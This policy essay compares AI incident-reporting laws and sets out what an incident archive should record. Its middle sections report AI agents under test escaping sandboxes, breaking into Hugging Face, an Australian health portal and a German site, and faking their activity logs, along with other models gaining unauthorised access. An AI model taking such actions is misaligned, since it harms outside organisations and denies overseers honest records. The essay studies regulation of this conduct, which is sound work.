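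California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents. Outside researchers will get only this annual report. If there are few incidents, even aggregated information may have to leave out most of the detail.

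Every frontier developer in California must report incidents, but the civil penalty that Kodama and Chen quote applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers would have to report incidents but would not face that penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

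### What developers publish about their models

SB 53 handles evaluations mainly by requiring developers to publish them. A developer that releases a new frontier model must post a transparency report. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the report's required contents include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. Mayer Brown does not list training compute among the required contents.

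Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted information for five years. The state therefore does not automatically receive the full version. A researcher comparing a 2026 model with one from 2032 may find that the developer has legally deleted the redacted details.

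SB 53 also requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law goes somewhat beyond reporting, since the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. It is still much closer to a reporting-first regime than a common standard would be, because each company chooses most of its own rules. However, enforcing rules that companies choose themselves may encourage them to promise less.

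The law requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including unreleased ones. Public reports usually leave out this information. Officials could learn about a danger before customers have access to the model. But the summaries present the company's own conclusions, and an analyst would need the tests behind them to judge whether those conclusions were sound.

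### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the 72-hour deadline as one of the main differences from California's law and notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. According to IRMI, an incident report must include the same four items as in California. The office may be able to use its rulemaking power to ask for more.

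Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. But New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, by filing a statement that identifies them and, if they are privately held, their owners. They will also pay a share of the cost of administering this requirement, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The fee sensibly addresses the funding question that held up the Consolidated Audit Trail. The registry is less useful because it will list companies, not the individual models that McKernon and colleagues wanted listed.

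Illinois followed in July. Its law is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties are those in the table.

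Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Having some disclosure before audits resembles reporting before rulemaking, except that legislators have already decided to require the audits, and the 2027 disclosures will not change that unless the legislature amends the law. The delay therefore does more to help companies prepare than to help the state learn from what they disclose.

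Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate across the country. That is probably right for companies, but anyone studying incidents will have three collections of reports to work with, and neither California nor New York lists a shared incident number among the contents of a report. The lack of a common identifier matters less here than it did for derivatives, because there are so few AI incidents that an official could sort out most duplicates by phone.

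The state laws have support from people usually wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

### Reporting and binding rules together in the EU

The EU comes closest to covering all three subjects. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also document how it trained and tested the model and give this to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. The Code of Practice sets out ways to meet the Act's broader duties, including the incident deadlines:

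- 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta had declined to sign when Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026. Companies that don't sign must show the AI Office by other means that they comply, so their incident reports may follow a different format. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

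The EU introduced reporting and testing requirements together rather than starting with reporting. The Code requires developers to evaluate their models and generally to bring in independent outside evaluators for each new model. It recommends giving those evaluators at least 20 business days before release. Developers therefore cannot avoid reporting results by running no tests, as they could under the reporting-first proposal. But because both requirements start together, there are no reports from before the testing requirement to serve as a baseline for judging what the testing achieved.

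Much of the information that EU rules require developers to document also stays with them. The Code requires companies to keep incident documentation for at least five years, and officials receive the training documentation only if they ask. An AI Office with few staff might rarely ask, which would leave the records scattered among developers instead of collected in one archive.

### The FRONTIER Act

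Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the federal bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
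|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Public transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

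The spending test should cover more of the well-funded start-ups that escape California's penalty, because a company can spend billions on training long before it earns $500 million in a year. The daily penalty would also be much harder to ignore, since a company that withheld an incident report for 30 days could owe $30 million.

The legislation would regulate more than *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum commentary, suggests by calling it "a visibility bill at heart" backed by strong enforcement. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and open the incident reporting system. Officials would therefore write the first binding rules before they had any reports from that system to learn from. The outside bodies would also apply a safety standard, judging whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic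 risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it.

The secretary of commerce would have an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A first order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

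Such a power would fit a reporting-first regime better than the bill's other binding rules would. In the earlier example, the chance of a sudden disaster sharply reduced how long it was worth waiting. If officials could stop such a disaster, they could justify spending longer learning. They would still have to recognise the danger in time, and nobody appears to have done that from the reports on Archegos.

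The bill would also prevent states from imposing new duties on developers related to outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this provision. One national system would be easier to search than three state ones. But the bill does not provide for moving the states' existing reports into the federal system, so analysts could lose the earliest years of data or have to assemble them from state offices.

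### The June 2026 order and early access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers before they release a model widely (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). CIO Dive calls this a striking about-face for an administration that had scrapped Biden's reporting requirement, and attributes it to the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model. The order explicitly does not authorize licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

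Officials with early access to a model can test it themselves and learn things that are not in the company's report. But early access is a poor basis for an archive. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the government defines the covered models narrowly, or reviews are too short. It adds that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

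Companies may also have less choice than the order suggests. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. "Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies, although an actual licensing law would give them published criteria and a right of appeal. The FRONTIER Act would offer some of that protection by making its emergency procedure the only way the federal government could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

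### Coverage and access

The last table applies the proposal's main tests to each regime.

| | Training runs | Evaluations | Incidents | What outside researchers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Yes, including planned runs | Red-team results | No | Nothing |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Mainly published risk assessments by large developers | Yes | Published documents, plus yearly totals in California |
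| EU | Notification, with details on request | Yes, and the Code requires testing | Yes | No general access to confidential reports |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Published results and outside assessments | Yes | Published documents and yearly totals |
| June 2026 order | Only what companies choose to share | Government testing by agreement | No | No general access |

Only the EU requires developers to report training runs, evaluations and incidents, and it does so alongside binding rules. The 2023 order required reports on training runs and tests, but not on later incidents. The American laws that replaced it require incident reports but don't cover training runs, so an analyst could not use those reports to find out whether incidents become more common as training compute grows, which is one of the first questions an archive should answer.

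None of the regimes gives approved researchers access to the confidential reports. FINRA, by contrast, gives universities access to data on bond trades. The FRONTIER Act would restrict incident reports to staff with a specific need to know. California permits a wider group of recipients, but all of them are in government. California's legislature could add approved researchers with a short amendment. This would be easier now, while there are few reports and no outsider has studied one.

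## What the first year of AI incident reporting captured and missed

California's duty to report AI incidents took effect on 1 January 2026, so the past year is a first test in AI of reporting before rulemaking. The test is rough because it has no comparison group. The reports are also confidential, so outsiders have to judge the system mainly by incidents they learned about in other ways.

### No public count

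Nobody has published the number of incident reports California has received. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether any had come in through the online portal. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, and that OpenAI's recent incident had not met the reporting threshold. He gave no number, and his answer suggests that none had come in, though he did not say so.

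The first official figures should come in the office's annual report, due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A very low count could mean that the definition of an incident is too narrow or that developers are failing to report, but it is very unlikely to mean that nothing worth reporting happened.

Outsiders also know little about enforcement. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI said it was complying. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

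### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. They were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an internal test of hacking ability (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

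Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. The victim, the public and some officials therefore knew within days, but they did not find out through SB 53. Snow acknowledged at the hearing that the state knew of this and similar incidents only because companies had chosen to disclose them.

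In this case, California probably lost little information because of the gap in the law. OpenAI seems to have disclosed the event publicly within the 15 days that SB 53 would have allowed, and it gave more detail than the law's short form requires. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than reports under SB 53 would be. But OpenAI disclosed the event after the victim had announced the attack. A developer whose victim had noticed nothing would have been under much less pressure to disclose.

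### Whether the breach was reportable

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer. As Arnold and Llerena explain, such an event has to meet three conditions:

1. The model used deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
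3. The event demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the breach met the first condition, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought it arguably met the second, since OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception. The third looked hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The law excludes only tests meant to provoke deception, so KQED's simpler explanation, that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, is probably too broad.

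In late August two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. They found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That finding makes the first condition much easier to meet. By then Snow had said that the incident fell below the threshold. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

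The state may still be right, because the third condition is vague and demanding. But under this definition, someone has to decide whether an event shows a rise in catastrophic risk before anyone has investigated it properly. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce that information. New York and Illinois have identical definitions, so both states will have the same problem when their laws take effect in January.

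California's legislators also seem to have had accidents after deployment in mind. The law's findings, printed in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts". The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, and one of the models had never been released. The EU's Code of Practice fits this case better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

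### Incidents that surfaced months later

Other victims waited much longer for an explanation. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not find out until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Also in September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

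| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| German website | May | September | Journalists reported it |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | September | The Australian government learned of it |
| Hugging Face | July | July | The victim announced it, then OpenAI did |
| Three intrusions by Anthropic's models | Before August | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic searched its own records |

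A delay like the one in Australia can include both the time a developer takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Better monitoring would shorten the first, while a legal deadline shortens only the second. SB 53 would probably have shortened neither in the Medicare case, because the effects were minor. The law also doesn't require a developer to notify the victim or a foreign government.

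OpenAI has since published many more cases. By 16 October it had described 19 in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). That is far more than any regulator has published, but most of the cases were already at least three months old, and OpenAI chose which ones to include and how to describe them. An analyst can't calculate a rate of misbehavior from these cases without knowing how many tests the company ran and how thoroughly it searched.

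Anthropic did provide such a figure. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed about 141,000 logs from its own tests and found three cases, or about one in 47,000, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The rate doesn't apply to OpenAI, whose tests and safeguards were different, but an archive could compare such rates from year to year.

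Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed publicly. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to California, Anthropic might never have searched, unless officials had warned it. As with TRACE, the one clear benefit came from publication. A regime that keeps most reports confidential would therefore need a quick way to alert other developers.

Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the breach and had not fixed the problem in time. According to Mission Local, the first irregular activity that OpenAI acknowledged was in May. Some of those events were probably near misses of the kind Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report them to officials, who might have overlooked them anyway, as supervisors apparently overlooked the reports on Archegos.

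### Models below the compute threshold

A wider definition of an incident would still leave out many models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, for example, fell below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed this on 4 December and added that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high. Anyone relying on those estimates would have thought the law covered more of Anthropic's models than it did.

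Coverage also depends on what counts as training. California's statute counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, which California's text does not mention. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating data. The total is 9 × 10^25 without data generation, just below California's threshold, and 1.1 × 10^26 with it, just above. Either total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25.

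A company that uses smaller models may still be covered by SB 53. California defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has done so, and a large company in that position must publish a safety framework. But the duty to report incidents depends on the model involved, so most of a regulated developer's new models can fall outside incident reporting. A rival that reached similar capability without crossing the threshold would have no duties under the law.

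Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that one of the models in the company's three intrusions was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should be lower. Guru may have meant only that the model wasn't among the company's most advanced. If it was also trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, California could not have required a report about it, however much harm it did.

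### What public reports can leave out

Developers' published risk reports are supposed to supply some of what incident reports miss. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows how much risk reports can leave out. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims it did not intend was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

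METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An archive of only the published reports would therefore preserve too favourable a view of the monitoring, and researchers comparing 2026 with later years would start from a mistaken baseline.

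The investigation at OpenAI had different limits. According to Mission Local, it covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although the irregular activity had begun by May. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator would probably ask about those first. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation, which could go further because it does not depend on terms the company sets.

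Both groups still found things that no legally required report would have contained, including the faked logs. Voluntary access produced better evidence in 2026 than compulsory reporting did. It also gave the companies control over what outsiders could examine or publish, and a company with more to hide could refuse access.

### From disclosures to proposed standards

The incidents quickly changed the politics. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune reported that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was calling for mandatory safety testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. A month later, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI may have been sincere, but it could also afford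 to comply with stricter rules more easily than a smaller competitor could.

Newsom responded on 18 September. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he referred to revelations that AI agents had hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. He gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the law on four subjects:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories
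- having independent bodies verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control, covering the recently reported cases

The recommendations, released on 18 November, went further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's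 *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

None of this is law yet. California still has no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and its new system of approved auditors is voluntary (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A new law there normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed it up. Standards passed in 2027 would therefore probably apply from January 2028, two years after incident reporting began. Only TRACE, among the financial mandates, went from first reports to a new rule in less than two years.

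### Whether reporting failed or made the case for rules

Critics say reporting failed and events overtook it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local the earlier bill would have brought state policy forward by about two years. The record supports much of this criticism, since there is no public sign that California learned of any of the summer's incidents through a mandatory report.

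It's less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented them. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but its compute threshold was also 10^26 operations, so it might have missed some of the same models. OpenAI's staff noticed irregular behaviour in May and did not stop it, and an annual auditor could easily have done no better.

SB 53 is also a weak version of reporting first. It requires no reports on training runs and covers very few near misses, so its failure to capture the summer's incidents reflects a narrow definition of what must be reported more than a problem with compulsory reporting in general. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law's approach, also conclude that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Still, supporters of reporting first can't dismiss the result entirely,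 because the legislature passed SB 53 after industry had objected to something stronger, and a future reporting law could be weakened in the same way.

On a more favourable reading, disclosed incidents produced a case for binding rules within a year. In 2024, members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 called the dangers behind it "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed the bill. Two years later he ordered work on several of the same measures. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as a response to growing public alarm and the recent incidents, which suggests that actual events persuaded him after predictions had failed to.

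However, there were other pressures at the same time. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators were already considering SB 813, the bill behind the voluntary auditing system, at the start of July, about two weeks before Hugging Face announced the breach. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about human extinction, and several industry leaders endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development. Without a comparable state that had no disclosures, nobody can separate the effect of the disclosures from the effects of these other pressures.

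The incidents also increased support for rules more than they shaped them. Independent audits and the kill switch came from the 2024 bill, and the proposed limit on recursive self-improvement addresses a danger that the summer's breaches did not involve. The wider definition of an incident and the requirement for verified plans to contain a model follow most directly from what happened, and the wider definition is another reporting duty.

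On this evidence, disclosure moved California towards binding rules, but SB 53's reporting duty had little to do with it. This gives some support to the idea that facts about incidents can lead to legislation quickly. It gives much weaker support to the idea that lawmakers can use an archive to decide which rules to write, because California had no archive to consult. The first annual report is due in the same month that Becerra has promised to act. If it contains few or no incidents, legislators will have to draft safety standards largely from company announcements, news reports and an investigation whose limits OpenAI set.

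## What an AI archive would need to record

California's first annual count of AI incidents may be close to zero. Even an accurate count of zero would be hard to interpret, because developers have trained so few frontier models that the absence of incidents could be due to luck rather than safety. Asquith and colleagues had data on 22.6 million bond trades, but an AI archive might receive a few hundred reports a year, so analysts would need to learn much more from each one.

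### Trades and training runs

| | Bond or derivatives trade | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Thousands or millions a day | Probably dozens a year |
| Contents of a report | Mostly numbers and standard codes | Some numbers, plus descriptions of data, methods and tests |
| Who knows the facts | Both parties | Mainly the developer |
| When the results appear | Prices often respond within days | Harm may emerge months after release |

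The practical lessons from finance should transfer to AI, though the statistical methods transfer much less well. In either field, a regulator needs to settle the reporting format before the first report arrives and collect a baseline before new rules take effect.

Suppose developers complete 30 training runs and none leads to a serious incident. If every run carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

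(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

After 30 runs without a serious incident, the risk could still be as high as nearly 10% per run. One serious incident in the 30 would raise that upper bound to about 15%.

| Runs without a serious incident | 95% upper bound on the risk per run |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At 30 runs a year, lowering the bound to 1% would take ten years. By then, analysts would learn little from the early runs, because the newer models would be far more capable and the risk would have changed.

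Judging a safety rule this way would be just as slow. If a rule cut the risk from 4% to 2% per run, the chance of 30 clean runs would be 55% with the rule and 29% without it. A clean record would therefore give lawmakers only weak evidence that the rule had worked.

### Near misses and evaluations

Near misses are much more common than disasters. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events.

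Suppose each run had a 1% risk of a serious incident, and there were 100 near misses for every serious incident. Thirty runs would produce an average of 0.3 serious incidents and 30 near misses. If near misses fell to 15 over the next 30 runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. Evaluations add more data, because developers can test every model hundreds of times whether or not anything goes wrong.

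But near misses are only useful as a warning if they have similar causes to the disasters. A developer could halve the number of agents that access the wrong database without making a biological attack any less likely. The number of reported near misses also depends on how willing staff are to report them, so a rise may reflect better reporting.

An archive would also need to record how much AI systems are used. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw incident counts cannot separate more harmful systems from more widely used ones. AI incidents in an OECD database rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), but AI use was also growing quickly, so the increase doesn't show whether the systems had become more dangerous. Sean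 McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation partly because governments know how safe flying is per mile. The equivalent for AI agents might be incidents per million tasks, but only developers know how many tasks their agents perform.

### What other industries learned

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues examined 11 reporting systems for medicines, transport and digital security. Both studies offer evidence on how to design a reporting system, but neither measures whether reporting would be worth its cost in AI.

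Compulsory reporting usually covers only grave events, such as deaths and serious injuries, but it produces most of the reports in some systems. By one estimate, mandatory reports from device manufacturers make up 90% of those in the Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch database. Some evidence suggests that reporting duties also change behaviour. According to Wei and Heim, Kesari found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. This is partial evidence on the effect of reporting to an authority, which the TRACE experiments could not measure. However, some of the effect may come from publicity, because at least one state, California, publishes its breach reports.

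Companies exploit vague definitions. Some states did not require a report if the stolen data were encrypted, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in the states that closed this loophole.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of severe events and expanding it later, because too many trivial reports can hide the serious ones. This is good advice for an agency that hears from thousands of hospitals, but it is less persuasive for frontier AI, which has few developers and where California's narrow definition has already excluded the events officials most needed to know about.

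Voluntary reporting has had one great success, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which aviation workers have sent more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use them to punish anyone. The railways copied the system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left.

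AI looks more like rail in this respect. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their staff rarely belong to unions, which help run some of aviation's other programmes. If one of five leading developers stayed out, the archive would miss a large part of the industry. It would probably be better to require developers to report near misses without penalising them for the near misses themselves. Wei and Heim say that near-miss reporting could be compulsory, and describe a consensus among researchers that it should not be punitive.

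Anonymity matters most for individuals who fear retaliation. Companies that report under a legal duty must normally identify themselves, though the authority may keep their names confidential. Legal protection can encourage both groups to report. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit, which suggests that many people would want the protection in writing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned Bloomberg Government that an AI database could expose companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that supports the database, replied that taking part would help a company prove it had acted responsibly.

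Wei and Heim also found that few systems succeed at both teaching safety lessons and punishing wrongdoing, because people hide mistakes from anyone who can fine them. An AI law could separate the two jobs by having a regulator receive reports of serious harm and a body without enforcement powers collect near misses and run the archive. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a voluntary US system be hosted by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards but does not regulate AI companies.

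Someone still has to follow up on reports. In the RADAR project, academics who investigated individual cases found some harmful drug reactions sooner than the Food and Drug Administration did alone, and their work led to changes in drug labels. This is one of the better arguments for giving outside researchers access to an AI archive.

### Records of training runs

A developer should report each large training run twice, first with the plan and expected capability, and then with the result. Analysts could then measure how well developers predict their models' capabilities. Belfield suggests a similar check on whether a company gave its evaluators the time and resources it had promised.

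Dates, computing power, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the location of the chips are easy to standardise. Training data is harder because no single figure can describe it. An archive could include a few yes-or-no questions about the riskiest material, such as whether the data contained genetic sequences, and record the rest as free text.

It is also getting harder to say where a training run begins and ends. Suppose a developer trains model A with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 1 × 10^25 to turn it into model B. If the record for B shows only the second figure, it reports a ninth of the total computation. Every record should therefore name the parent model, and the archive should add up the computation used for a model and all its predecessors. McKernon and colleagues propose grouping related models into families, partly so that developers can keep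 full details only for the most capable members. That would save work but could leave out smaller models that fall below the threshold, so the short record should remain compulsory for every member of a family.

Belfield notes that companies may regard training dates and computing power as commercially sensitive, since competitors could use them to guess costs and release plans. This information loses most of its value to competitors once the model is on sale. A cluster's location may not stay secret, because satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply.

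### Records of evaluations

The same model can get very different scores on the same test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, which scored 63.7 on a test of general knowledge in one report and 48.8 in another. The cause was the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. A regulator who saw only the two scores might have thought they came from different models, one much more capable than the other.

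An AI agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the code that lets a model use tools and work through a task. On one test of scientific computing, switching scaffolds made one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus more accurate and another less accurate.

Batzner and colleagues have built a shared format for evaluation results and a public database that uses it. Each record covers who ran the test, which model they tested, the settings, and how to read the score. A separate file can hold the model's answer to every question. Contributors cannot alter a record after the database accepts it, so they have to file a correction instead. If two groups disagree, both results stay. An official archive should copy these rules, since a later analyst may need to know what officials believed at the time.

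By May 2026 the database covered more than 22,000 models, but much of the information was missing. Every record included the model's name, but an average of only 23% across 31 source formats included the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed about 102,000 public results and found similar gaps:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.
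- Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of those details and the developers none.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test.
- Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the groups.

The last figure comes from the small minority of tests that have several reporters, so it may not apply to the rest. It still suggests that a single developer's score is an unreliable basis for a rule.

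Testers who spend a month looking for a dangerous ability will find more than testers who spend a day, but a format cannot fully capture this difference because effort has no standard unit. The closest substitutes are the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools available, the hours of expert time, and whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. With those five facts, a later analyst could at least tell whether a "fail" came from a serious attempt. The authority could also ask every developer to run a small common set of tests with identical settings, but that would be a rule about testing, which goes beyond the proposal.

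### Records of incidents

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes a template that a government could adopt with few changes. The reporter files an initial report, then follow-ups and a final report under one incident number. Each date and quantity is labelled "known", "estimated" or "unknown". The labels help because a company that has to enter an exact figure on the second day will probably guess, and the guess may stay in the archive permanently.

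There is no agreed way to count a fault that affects 5,000 customers, which could be recorded as one incident or as 5,000. The authority should pick a convention and keep to it. Counting one incident for each underlying fault, with a separate field for the number of occurrences, would preserve both figures.

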